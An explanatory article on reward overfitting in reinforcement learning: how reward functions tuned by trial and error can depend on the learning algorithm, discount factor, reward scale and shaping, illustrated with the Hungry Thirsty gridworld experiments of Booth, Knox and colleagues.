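# Reward functions tuned by trial and error and their dependence on the learning algorithm

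## What is trial-and-error reward design, and what is reward overfitting?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trying actions. A reward function gives the agent a number at each step, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Engineers rarely write the right reward function at the first attempt. In trial-and-error reward design, they write a reward function, train an agent with it, look at the resulting behaviour, and revise the function until the behaviour is acceptable. This process can lead to reward overfitting, in which the final reward function works well because of the particular algorithm and settings used during tuning, and may do worse than a rejected alternative when the algorithm changes.

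### Agents, rewards and returns

An agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated robot arm, a board game or a grid of squares. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the environment moves from its current state to a new one, and the reward function returns a number. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. One run through the task is an episode, and the record of its states and actions is a trajectory.

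Training does not aim at the reward of any single step. It aims at the return, the accumulated reward of a whole trajectory τ:

G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σₜ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step into the future. OpenAI's online primer *Part 1* gives two reasons for discounting: money now is better than money later, and without discounting, the sum of rewards over an endless task may not be finite.

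Small changes in γ matter a good deal. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, Knox recommends working out how many steps a reward takes to fall to a tenth of its weight. It takes about 229 steps at γ = 0.99, about ten at 0.8, and between three and four at 0.5. Formally, γ is part of the task, since it helps determine which policy is best. But Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, the main experimental study of reward overfitting, that practitioners usually choose γ to make learning workable, so it behaves like another setting of the algorithm.

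### Four ways to learn from the same reward

Hyperparameters are settings an engineer fixes before training. A learner is a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters, and a learning context is a learner, its environment and its discount factor. Booth and colleagues worked with four algorithms.

Q-learning, the oldest and simplest of them, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a: an estimate of the return that follows from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, write the update after each step like this:

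Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b)]

The bracket holds the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b in the next state s′. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards that sum. If the old estimate is 2 and the sum is 4, a learning rate of 0.05 moves the estimate to 2.1, and a rate of 0.25 moves it to 2.5.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest current estimate might never discover a better one, so it also needs to explore. Q-learning agents commonly explore by taking a random action with a small probability ε. Booth and colleagues set ε to 0.15.

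DDQN (double deep Q-network) replaces the table with a neural network and corrects a bias toward overestimating the value of actions. The bias arises because taking the maximum over noisy estimates favours the ones that happen to be too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) demonstrated substantial overestimation in some Atari games. DDQN corrects this by using one set of network weights to choose the next action and another to estimate its value, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains.

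A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a policy directly. One network, the actor, outputs a probability for each action, and a second, the critic, estimates the expected return. Actions that do better than the critic's estimate become more probable. PPO (proximal policy optimization) uses the same pair of networks but clips each update to limit how far the policy moves. Both explore through an entropy term, a bonus in the training objective for keeping the action probabilities spread out.

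All four pursue a high return. They differ in how they estimate it, how they explore, and how quickly they abandon an early impression.

### Why designers write dense rewards

The designer of an agent usually cares about something simple to state, such as whether the robot picked up the cube. The measure of success applied to the finished behaviour is called the task metric. The obvious reward function gives 1 when the metric registers success and 0 otherwise, which is a sparse reward. Booth and colleagues quote standard textbook advice that favours something like this, namely that a reward should specify what the agent should achieve and leave open how.

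With a sparse reward, every trajectory has a return of zero until the untrained agent succeeds by chance, so the algorithm has no reason to prefer one trajectory over another. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason practitioners use sparse rewards less often than their simplicity would suggest. Designers instead use dense rewards, which also give reward for intermediate steps. For the cube, a dense reward might add up three terms, one for moving the gripper close to the cube, one for lifting it and one for holding it at the target height. Adding reward for intermediate behaviour to speed up learning is called shaping.

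Shaping can produce unintended behaviour because the agent maximizes the accumulated reward, regardless of why the designer included each term. In a small example from Knox, an agent has to reach a goal square and receives a reward of 1 for every move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. The return therefore counts moves towards the goal, and the agent can increase it forever by repeatedly stepping back and approaching again without ever arriving, even though each individual reward seems sensible.

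A designer therefore wants a reward function that ranks behaviour the way the task metric does and is easy to learn from. How easy it is to learn from depends on the learning algorithm.

### The tuning loop

Nobody has a formula that achieves both, so designers iterate. Knox describes four steps: they write down a candidate problem, including its reward function; pick a reinforcement learning algorithm for testing; train a policy; and, if the policy is wrong, change the problem, especially the reward function, and repeat the process.

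In the cube example, the designer starts with the three-term reward, picks PPO because the code is available, and trains overnight. The arm learns to lift the cube to the right height but drops it at once, so the designer raises the reward for holding and retrains. Now the arm might hover near the cube without touching it, so the designer lowers the reward for proximity. After several rounds, the arm holds the cube for two seconds in eight out of ten attempts, and the designer stops.

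The designer in that story always judged the reward and PPO together. If the arm had failed because PPO explored too little, the designer would have seen a bad policy, changed the reward, and perhaps found a version that made up for the poor exploration. Trial and error alone would not have shown the designer whether the change fixed a flaw in the reward or compensated for PPO. Muslimani and colleagues list this problem, along with the computation required, among the drawbacks of judging rewards by watching trained agents.

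Language models now also run the trial-and-error loop that researchers have run by hand. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of such systems, describes one round of Eureka, a program that has a language model write reward functions as code. The model wrote eight rewards for making a simulated robot press a button. PPO trained a policy on each for a million steps, and the policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the model statistics on how that reward's components had behaved during training, for the next revision.

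### How common the practice is

The best figures come from a survey in the appendix of Booth and colleagues' paper. They recruited practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year, from the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies and from two US research universities. Twenty-four people completed the survey. Half had most recently worked on a robotics task and a third on a gridworld, a simple environment made of squares.

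Twenty-two of the 24 respondents had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Eighteen had judged it by watching the agent's behaviour after training, and 15 by plotting a performance metric during training. Only two had scored example trajectories, which can be done without training an agent. When performance plateaued at an unsatisfactory level, 13 changed the reward and 11 changed the algorithm or its hyperparameters. Respondents could tick several answers, so some may well have done both. Over a long project, the reward and the algorithm can end up adjusted to each other.

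Fifteen respondents had started with a reward that someone else had written, taken from a publication or a shared implementation. This reuse matters because the next user may well have a different learning algorithm.

Twenty-four volunteers from four institutions, each reporting on their most recent project, are weak evidence for an exact percentage. Even a random sample of that size would put the true share anywhere between about three quarters and nearly everyone, and this sample was not random. It still seems safe to conclude that trial and error is the normal method, and Knox reports it for all eight autonomous-driving papers whose authors described their design process to his group.

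### A definition of reward overfitting

Booth and colleagues give the idea a formal definition. Let M(τ) be the task metric's score for a trajectory τ. Let D₁ be the learning contexts in which the designer tuned the reward, and D the wider distribution of contexts from which D₁ comes. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which both of these hold:

average M with r₁ over D₁ > average M with r₂ over D₁

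average M with r₁ over D < average M with r₂ over D

Each average is taken over the trajectories of agents trained with the given reward in the given contexts. So r₁ has the higher average in the contexts where the designer tuned it, but the lower average over the wider range. As an invented example, suppose agents trained with r₁ score 150 using DDQN and 20 using A2C, while agents trained with r₂ score 100 using either algorithm. A designer who tests only with DDQN will choose r₁. But r₁ averages 85 over the two algorithms, weighted equally, and r₂ averages 100, so r₁ is overfit.

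The definition only compares two rewards, so an overfit reward might still train good agents with every learner and merely have a lower average than some other reward. The definition is also easy to satisfy. Suppose a designer finds the single best reward for one learner. That reward is overfit if any other reward has a higher average over D, which is almost always the case when different learners have different optimal rewards (a learner's optimal reward is the one that leads it to the highest score on the task metric). Showing that overfitting exists is therefore a modest result. The claim that tuned rewards succeed only with the learner they were tuned on is much stronger, and it needs evidence about how often changing the learner hurts performance and by how much.

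Overfitting is also different from getting the task wrong. A reward is valid if its optimal behaviour scores as well on the task metric as any behaviour can. A valid reward can still be overfit, because validity depends on what a perfect optimiser would do, while overfitting depends on what real learners do after limited training.

Booth and colleagues adapted their definition of reward overfitting from supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. A model overfits when it performs better than another model on the training examples but worse on the full population they came from. Engineers detect this by testing the model on examples kept out of training. In reward design, the reward function corresponds to the model, and learning contexts correspond to the examples. The contexts used during tuning are the training set, and any other algorithm, hyperparameter setting or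 environment can serve as test data.

The analogy shows what can go wrong but gives little help in measuring it. Someone who builds a photo classifier can at least try to sample from the photos that users will upload. There is no agreed population of learners to sample from, so nobody can say how often PPO with a learning rate of 0.005 should appear in D. Whether a reward counts as overfit can depend on the choice of D. In the invented example, r₁ stops being overfit once DDQN makes up more than about 62% of D, although neither reward has changed. A team that will only ever use DDQN could reasonably say that its D contains nothing else and that r₁ is the better reward.

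Designers also don't choose their contexts at random. Booth and colleagues concede that someone who has just tried a reward with one algorithm is more likely to try it next with the same algorithm and a different setting than with a new algorithm. Ten rounds of tuning may therefore be closer to one training example than to ten.

### The Hungry Thirsty gridworld

An experimenter can measure overfitting only in a task that has an undisputed metric and needs little enough computation to run many thousands of times. Booth and colleagues used a modified version of Hungry Thirsty, a task that Singh and colleagues introduced in 2009 to study where useful rewards come from.

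The agent moves on a 6 × 6 grid, or 4 × 4 in a smaller version, with walls that block some moves. Food is in one randomly chosen corner and water in another, and both stay there throughout an agent's training. An episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it removes hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water and removes thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The task metric is the number of steps in an episode on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking helps only by making it possible to eat.

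A good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats at every step until it is thirsty again, and walks back to the water. This is harder when the food and water are farther apart. On the larger grid, the distance ranges from 5 to 16 steps, depending on which corners they are in. An agent that has just drunk has about a 59% chance of still not being thirsty after 5 steps, but only about a 19% chance after 16, so in the worst layouts it is usually too thirsty to eat by the time it reaches the food.

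In Booth and colleagues' experiments, the reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. A reward function is therefore four numbers, one for each combination, written in square brackets in the order shown here.

| Position | Situation | Sparse reward | Best reward found by Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| 2 | hungry only | 0 | −0.01 |
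| 3 | thirsty only | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | neither | 1 | 0.5 |

The sparse reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], expresses the task metric directly, since its undiscounted sum over an episode is the number of steps without hunger. Singh and colleagues found the dense reward in the last column by trying 3,240 candidates for the original version of the task, in which a Q-learning agent ran for 75,000 steps without a reset. The dense reward penalizes hunger slightly less when the agent is not thirsty, a distinction that the metric ignores. It also gives a higher reward for being fed and thirsty than for being fed and not thirsty. This looks perverse, but the agent is so rarely fed that Singh and colleagues left those situations out when they measured how much a penalty for thirst helps.

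The reward does not depend on the agent's location, so a designer cannot reward the agent for walking towards the water or the food. The designer sets only four numbers, which leaves fairly little room for shaping, and therefore for overfitting, compared with a typical robotics reward that has many weighted terms.

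## Why would the best reward depend on the learner?

A reward function affects behaviour only through the learner that trains on it, so a designer can ask which reward works best for a particular learner. Singh and colleagues formalised this question in the paper that introduced Hungry Thirsty. Their framework explains why the best reward can differ from the task metric and why it can change with the learner.

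### The optimal reward problem

The framework has four parts: a learner L, a set of candidate reward functions, a distribution of environments, and a task metric M. Training L with a reward R in an environment E produces a history h, the record of everything the agent did from its first step to its last. The optimal reward R* is the candidate with the highest expected score:

R* = argmax over R of 𝔼[M(h)], where h comes from training L with R in E

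Singh and colleagues call M "fitness" because they think of evolution as the designer. The name for the search comes from Sorg's later dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011).

Here M is computed over the whole history, not only the final behaviour. If two rewards lead to the same final behaviour, the one that gets the agent eating sooner will score higher. Booth and colleagues also sum the metric over all of training in their computational experiments.

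Suppose first that L is a perfect optimiser, which follows the behaviour with the highest expected return from the very first step, whatever the reward. If M itself is the reward, L produces the behaviour with the highest expected M. Any other reward leads L to some behaviour too, but that behaviour can't score above the maximum. A different reward can tie with M and can never beat it. (This assumes that the designer can write M as a sum of per-step rewards, as in Hungry Thirsty.)

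The argument fails for a limited learner. When trained with M as its reward, such a learner may end up far below the maximum, and a different reward might bring it closer. Whether any other reward helps, and which one, depends on the learner's particular limitations.

In Singh and colleagues' second experiment, an agent moves around a grid with two boxes. It can get food only by opening a closed box and eating on the next step, before the food escapes. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so the metric stays at zero during that time whatever the agent does. The researchers searched about 54,000 rewards. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, which made opening boxes attractive even when they were empty. Agents with this reward practised for 10,000 steps and ate at nearly their full rate as soon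 as food appeared, whereas agents whose reward depended only on hunger had to start learning at that point. A planner that already knew the rules would not have needed the practice.

In Hungry Thirsty, every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward included a penalty for thirst. The best penalty was small, about 0.04 per step, and performance dropped quickly when the penalty was larger or smaller. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time, but they made drinking so attractive that the agent ate too little.

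### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) generalise this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They separate the designer's reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from the internal reward, which the agent maximises. They claim that agents with limited computation often do better when the two differ, and that the best internal reward depends on the kind of limit. They also conjecture that the advantage disappears for an agent without limits.

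Their first experiment directly varied one of the learner's limits, the number of steps it could plan ahead. A simulated bird forages in a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors, and a worm sits at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, another appears in a different corridor. Looking eight steps ahead is always enough. With a shorter look-ahead, the worm is sometimes too far away to affect the bird's plan, and then the designer's reward (1 for eating, 0 otherwise) makes every action look equally good. The internal reward added a term for taking actions that the bird had not taken recently in its current position, which made it search systematically.

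The researchers tuned the weight on this term separately for each planning depth. At depth zero the bird acted at random, so no reward could help. At depth eight or more the designer's reward was already optimal. At depths in between, the tuned reward helped a great deal, and in some cases a bird using it did at least as well as a bird that looked two steps further ahead with the designer's reward.

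The next three experiments used agents that could plan with no limit on how far ahead they looked but had a faulty picture of the world. In the first, the bird can't see the worm until it reaches it. In the second, it can't tell two squares of a dark room apart. In the third, a fan blows it away from the worm, and its model can't represent this. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per step.

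| Agent's limit | Random actions | Designer's reward | Best internal reward | Reference agent without the limit, or best available route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see the worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Can't tell two squares apart | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Can't model the wind | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

In the first row, the agent with the designer's reward did far worse than one acting at random, even though that reward matches the goal exactly. The agent planned confidently with a model that could not predict where the food was.

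Sorg and colleagues built the foraging environments to expose particular limits and chose reward features they expected to help. Their results show that a limited agent can gain a lot from a reward other than the metric, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary engineering.

Two of the results also count against the strong claim that a tuned reward succeeds only with the learner it was tuned on. The reward tuned for the dark room scored 0.0782 in the windy environment, against 0.0806 for the reward tuned there, and a rounded compromise between the two did well in both. The agent was the same in both environments, so this result tests only a change of environment. The last experiment varied the learner, a Q-learning agent that had to swing a two-link arm above a line, by changing how finely it divided the arm's positions and speeds. Nearly the same internal reward, the height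 of the tip minus 0.1, was best at every resolution, and it beat the designer's reward at all but the coarsest. An optimal reward can therefore depend on the learner but change little when the learner changes moderately.

### When a new discount factor changes the target

A reward that works in one learning context can fail in another, either because the optimal behaviour under it changes or because the same behaviour becomes harder to learn. Changing the discount factor can have either effect.

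One reward in Booth and colleagues' large sweep, [−0.05, −0.1, 1.0, 0.5], changes the optimal behaviour. It differs from Singh and colleagues' best reward only in the second number, which is −0.1 instead of −0.01. This makes being hungry worse without thirst than with it, so an agent that drinks loses an extra 0.05 per step until its first meal.

Suppose the agent is at the water, hungry and thirsty, and the food is at its nearest, five steps away. If it never drinks, it receives −0.05 at every step. At γ = 0.5, this is worth

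−0.05 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5² + …) = −0.1

If it drinks, it receives −0.05 for that step, then −0.1 for each of the next six steps (five moves and the first bite), and only then a positive reward. To give drinking every advantage, suppose that thirst never interrupts the walk and that every later step pays the maximum of 1.0. The total is then

−0.05 − 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5⁶) + 1.0 × (0.5⁷ + 0.5⁸ + …) ≈ −0.13

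Even on these terms, drinking is worse than staying thirsty. The optimal behaviour at γ = 0.5 is to stay thirsty and never eat again, and a longer walk to the food makes drinking even less worthwhile.

At γ = 0.99 the order reverses. If we treat the episode as endless, staying thirsty is worth −0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = −5. Drinking, walking to the food, eating until thirsty and walking back is worth about +15, allowing for the trips on which thirst returns too early.

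Booth and colleagues trained 1,000 Q-learning agents with this reward at each discount factor, for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps. The agents averaged about 50 steps without hunger per episode at γ = 0.99 and about 5 at γ = 0.5. The 90% bounds on the average total across all episodes were 91,486 and 106,754 steps at γ = 0.99, and 2,312 and 17,580 at γ = 0.5. Random exploration probably accounts for many of the meals at γ = 0.5. This reward is an extreme case, because the researchers picked it for retraining after it showed one of the largest differences in the sweep.

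They also ran it at γ = 0.8, where the bounds were 73,935 and 89,204, or about 41 steps per episode. The same kind of calculation, with the chance of thirst included, gives a break-even distance of about seven steps. Drinking is still optimal when the food is close to the water, but not when it is far away. A modest drop makes sense because an agent gets most of its meals in the close layouts.

At γ = 0.5, a perfect optimiser of this reward would also have stayed thirsty, so changing the algorithm would not have solved the problem. The Q-learning agents failed at the designer's task because their behaviour was roughly optimal for the reward and discount factor they were given.

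The sparse reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], doesn't have this weakness. Staying thirsty is worth exactly 0 at any discount factor γ, and any route to the food is worth more than 0. Problems arise when a reward penalizes the agent for early steps that lead to later gains, because γ determines how much those gains count relative to the penalties.

### Scaling the reward

Changing a reward in a way that can't alter the optimal behaviour isolates the effect on learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) cover two such changes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A designer can multiply every reward by the same positive number, or add a particular kind of shaping based on a "potential" for each state. They also prove that any other change may alter the optimal behaviour unless the designer knows something more about the environment. For example, if the designer knows that all episodes have the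 same length, adding a constant to every reward is also safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the analysis to the full set of safe changes for a given task.

All three changes can still affect how a learner learns. Scaling is the simplest. It multiplies every return by the same number c, so the ranking of behaviours stays the same. But A2C and PPO also receive an entropy bonus. If β is the weight on this bonus and H is the entropy, then scaling the reward by c gives

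c × reward + βH = c × (reward + (β/c) × H)

Multiplying the reward by c therefore has the same effect on the balance between reward and exploration as dividing the entropy bonus by c. Booth and colleagues set the bonus's coefficient, β, to 0.01. A designer who replaces [0, 0, 1, 1] with [0, 0, 10, 10] has in effect cut β to 0.001, perhaps without realising that the exploration setting has changed.

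*Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) also says that the ratio of the entropy bonus to the reward scale determines how much the agent explores. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced an algorithm that maximises reward and entropy together, and found it particularly sensitive to reward scale. When rewards were too small, the agent chose its actions almost uniformly at random and performance dropped substantially. The best scale varied between environments, and the paper reports that it was the only setting that needed tuning.

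In tabular Q-learning, by contrast, making every reward c times larger doesn't change the agent's behavior at any step, provided the table starts at zero, exploration is ε-greedy and the random draws are the same. The first update changes an entry by c times as much as before. Every later update combines an old entry, a reward and the best next entry, all c times larger, so the whole table stays exactly c times larger throughout training, and each state's highest-valued action is the same as before.

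For a Q-learning table that starts at zero, the size of the rewards makes no difference at any learning rate. This conflicts with an intuition Booth and colleagues offer before their experiments, that large rewards might prevent convergence when the learning rate is high.

The intuition is more reasonable for neural networks. In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimate that the gradients used to train a value network grow roughly with the square of the reward scale, and those used to train a policy network grow in proportion to it. When they slowly increased the scale during training, average performance rose by 11.5% over 30 Atari games and by 18.5% over eight simulated robotics tasks. Their method leaves old experiences stored at the old scale, which gives newer ones more weight, and some of the gain may come from that rather than from the scale itself.

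### Adding a constant

Adding a constant to every reward adds the same total to every trajectory if all trajectories from a given state have the same length. Knox points out that this condition holds for endless tasks and tasks with a fixed time limit, such as Hungry Thirsty, but not for the many tasks that end at a goal or a failure. For example, an agent that receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal does best by getting there quickly, but adding 2 to every reward gives it +1 per step, so it then does best by never reaching the goal.

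Even where a shift is safe, it strongly affects how Q-learning agents behave, because it changes how untried actions compare with tried ones. Suppose the table starts at zero and every ordinary step gives −0.05. The first time the agent tries an action, that action's estimate falls below zero. The untried actions in that state are still at zero, so they look better, and the agent tries each of them in turn. If every ordinary step gives +0.05 instead, the estimate for the first action tried rises above zero, so the agent keeps repeating it and tries the others only when it occasionally moves at random.

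*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) quantifies this. Adding k to every reward raises all the true values by k/(1 − γ), so starting the value estimates at zero with shifted rewards is equivalent to starting them at −k/(1 − γ) with the original rewards. The starting estimates are therefore optimistic when k is negative and pessimistic when it is positive.

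The best direction to shift rewards depends on the learner. Sun and colleagues found that negative shifts helped agents that explore for themselves, while positive shifts helped agents that learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded experience. An offline learner can't try an action to check an optimistic estimate of its value, so it does better to distrust actions missing from its data.

Singh and colleagues suspected the same effect in Hungry Thirsty. The simplest hunger-based rewards, which were positive when the agent was fed and zero otherwise, did very poorly, while rewards that could use any two numbers did much better. The only real difference is the shift, since scale has almost no effect on a Q-learning table that starts near zero. Singh and colleagues guessed that, without negative numbers, the agent never gets the extra exploration that comes from optimistic estimates.

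Booth and colleagues' appendix contains an even cleaner comparison, though they don't present it as one. Two of the rewards they retrained are exact copies of the sparse reward, apart from scale and shift:

[−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] = 0.55 × [0, 0, 1, 1] − 0.05

[−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1] = 1.1 × [0, 0, 1, 1] − 1

All episodes are equally long, so both rewards have the same optimal behaviour as the sparse reward at any given γ. At γ = 0.99, the first scored between 90,442 and 105,710 and was the best reward in the sweep, while the second scored between 9,998 and 25,266. But at γ = 0.5, the second was the third-best. Since the two rewards have the same optimal behaviour at a given γ, the difference in their scores must come from how the agent learns.

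Optimistic initial estimates are a likely explanation. Apart from scale, the first reward is the sparse reward minus 0.09 and the second is the sparse reward minus 0.91, where one step without hunger counts as 1. At γ = 0.99, subtracting these constants is equivalent to starting every estimate about 9 too high for the first reward and about 91 too high for the second. At γ = 0.5, the figures are only 0.2 and 1.8.

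The learning rate α determines how quickly the agent loses this optimism. If all the nearby estimates are equally inflated, one update removes a fraction α(1 − γ) of the excess. With α = 0.05, that is 2.5% per update at γ = 0.5 but only 0.05% at γ = 0.99. On the 6 × 6 grid the table has 864 entries, so 400,000 steps allow fewer than 500 updates per entry on average. At γ = 0.99, roughly four fifths of the initial excess would remain at the end. An excess of about 7 is small enough for real meals to outweigh it, but an excess of about 70 would keep the agent trying one thing after another. This rough calculation assumes that the table starts near zero, as Singh and colleagues' did, but it shows how a discount factor, a learning rate and a harmless-looking constant can together determine whether a reward works.

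### Potential-based shaping

The remaining safe change lets a designer give hints about individual states. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number expressing how promising each state s is, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Moving to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. Over a whole trajectory the intermediate terms cancel:

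Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent started, so it can't change the ranking of behaviours. An agent can't gain extra reward by walking in circles, as it could in Knox's goal-square example.

For tabular Q-learning, this kind of shaping amounts to a choice of starting values. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose Q-values start Φ(s) higher, if both have the same experiences. An ε-greedy agent compares only the values of actions within one state, and Φ(s) raises all of them equally, so the two agents also behave alike.

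The benefit of shaping therefore depends on the starting values in the table. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a 25 × 25 grid with an ideal potential, the true value of each state. With this potential, the shaped reward is exactly zero for every optimal action and lower for every mistake. An agent whose table started at zero learned quickly, but agents that started at −1 or +1 failed to converge in 100,000 steps.

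The best reward depends on the learner because the learner's initial estimates affect its first update. If all estimates start at Q₀, trying an action raises its estimate only when the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. When Q₀ is too high, trying even a correct action lowers its estimate, so the agent keeps trying others. When Q₀ is too low, trying some wrong actions raises their estimates, so the agent repeats them.

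Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to shift the potential by a constant that matches the starting values and the ordinary step reward. It also worked with DQN, the neural-network method from which DDQN derives. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and receives −1 per step, only two of the shifts they tried produced agents that solved the task reliably, and the better one cancelled the −1. But a shift can backfire. In a gridworld with −1 per step, the shifted potential gave a large bonus for ending an episode, however it ended, and some agents got stuck returning to the square where time had run out in an earlier episode.

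The guarantee for potential-based shaping also depends on the discount factor, because γ appears in the formula. Suppose a designer writes the shaping term for γ = 0.99, and someone later trains an agent on the same reward with γ = 0.8. The agent receives 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s), but the safe term would now be 0.8Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The difference is

0.19Φ(s′)

and the agent collects it at every step. It does not cancel over a trajectory. It acts as an ordinary reward for spending time in promising states.

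In an invented example, an agent is in a state with Φ = 10, next to a goal that gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. Going to the goal gives 5 − 10 = −5. If the shaping uses the agent's own discount factor, waiting forever gives −10, whether that factor is 0.99 or 0.8, so the agent goes to the goal. If the shaping uses 0.99 but the agent's discount factor is 0.8, waiting gives −0.1 per step, or −0.5 in total, so the best behaviour is to stand beside the goal and never enter it. Changing γ in a configuration file can therefore change the best behaviour, even when the reward came with a proof of safety.

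Most practical rewards have no such guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) notes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct shaping that may change the optimal behaviour. Knox reports that eight of the autonomous-driving papers his group examined in depth used shaping, none of them with a recognised safe method.

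## How far do reward rankings change with the algorithm and its settings?

Constants, scales and discount factors can change how well a reward works. To find out how often this happens and how much it hurts performance, Booth and colleagues trained agents on thousands of Hungry Thirsty rewards in several learning contexts and compared the scores. They hypothesized that a reward can work in one context and fail in another, that the best reward can differ between contexts, and that rankings of rewards in different contexts are uncorrelated.

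### The two experiments

The first experiment used tabular Q-learning on the 6 × 6 grid. Each of a reward's four numbers could be 0, ±0.05, ±0.1, ±0.5 or ±1, which makes 6,561 combinations. Booth and colleagues removed rewards that paid at least as much for being hungry but not thirsty as for either fed situation, since an agent would do best under these by standing at the water and drinking. They report that 5,196 rewards remained. (The rule as stated would leave 3,996, so either the rule or the count contains a mistake.)

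For each reward, they trained ten agents at each of three discount factors (γ = 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5) with a learning rate of 0.05, and ten more at a learning rate of 0.25 with γ = 0.99. This made about 208,000 agents, each trained for 2,000 episodes. An agent's score was the number of steps without hunger over all of its training. Agents trained on the best rewards averaged around 100,000, or 50 steps per 200-step episode.

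The second experiment compared Q-learning, DDQN, A2C and PPO. Training one agent with a neural network took between 3 and 11 minutes, so the researchers could not test the full set of rewards. They used 107 rewards written by participants in their human study, keeping only those that were valid when the food and water were close together. They trained ten agents per reward and algorithm, this time for 5,000 episodes.

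### Rewards that work in one context and fail in another

Booth and colleagues illustrate the first hypothesis with a reward that ranks in the top quarter in one context and the bottom quarter in another. This standard is easy to meet. If the two rankings were unrelated, one reward in 16, or about 325 of the 5,196, would meet it by chance.

The size of the gaps is more informative. For each comparison, the researchers took the three rewards with the largest gaps and trained 1,000 new agents with each. All nine gaps remained. Going by the midpoints of the published intervals, agents trained with [−1, −1, 0.5, −0.5] averaged about 47 steps without hunger per episode at γ = 0.5 and fewer than 3 at γ = 0.99. Changing the learning rate had a smaller effect. Agents trained with the three rewards chosen for that comparison averaged 31 to 39 steps at a rate of 0.05 and 11 to 16 at 0.25.

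In the most striking case, the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. The DDQN score is about 46 steps without hunger per episode, while the A2C score is roughly one successful bite every 47 episodes.

The second number helps explain A2C's failure. An agent that stands at the water and drinks is hungry but not thirsty, and this reward gives it up to 0.2 per step. Going back and forth between water and food yields about 0.40 per step when they are five steps apart, but only about 0.13 when they are 16 apart. The reward is therefore invalid in the farthest layout, where the optimal behaviour is to stay at the water. In the closest layout, alternating is better, but a learner that settles too early can get stuck at the water. A score of 107 is consistent with an agent that learned to stay there in every layout.

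Booth and colleagues repeated this comparison with 30 more runs per algorithm. The averages were about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C, a gap of 124,000, which is just over half the 232,000 gap between the well-known original averages. The 90% intervals don't overlap, but they look too narrow. Their width implies an assumption that no agent could score above about 197,000, which is reasonable for 2,000 episodes but not for 5,000, and DDQN's original average was already higher than that. A separate rank test doesn't need this assumption and still gives p < 0.01, so the difference is real.

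### Lucky winners

Some shrinkage was to be expected, because this reward had the highest DDQN score of all 107. The highest average in a long list tends to reflect good luck over the ten runs as well as a good reward.

Suppose that all 5,196 rewards were equally good, with a true average of 80,000, and that chance gave their ten-run averages a standard deviation of 10,000. The highest of those averages would be around 117,000. A researcher would pick that reward as the best even though it was no better than the others, and its average over new runs would be about 80,000. Repeating the exercise in another context would produce a different winner.

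The general rule is

𝔼[max X] ≥ max 𝔼[X]

The expected value of the highest noisy score is at least as high as the best true average. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces Q-learning's overestimated action values to this inequality, and DDQN was designed to reduce that bias. Choosing between settings or rewards by their noisy scores introduces the same bias. It grows with more candidates and shrinks with more runs, as *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains for hyperparameters. In that paper, ordinary tuning with ten runs or fewer was several times more biased than the paper's own method, which chooses one setting for many environments. The paper describes such small numbers of runs as common in the literature.

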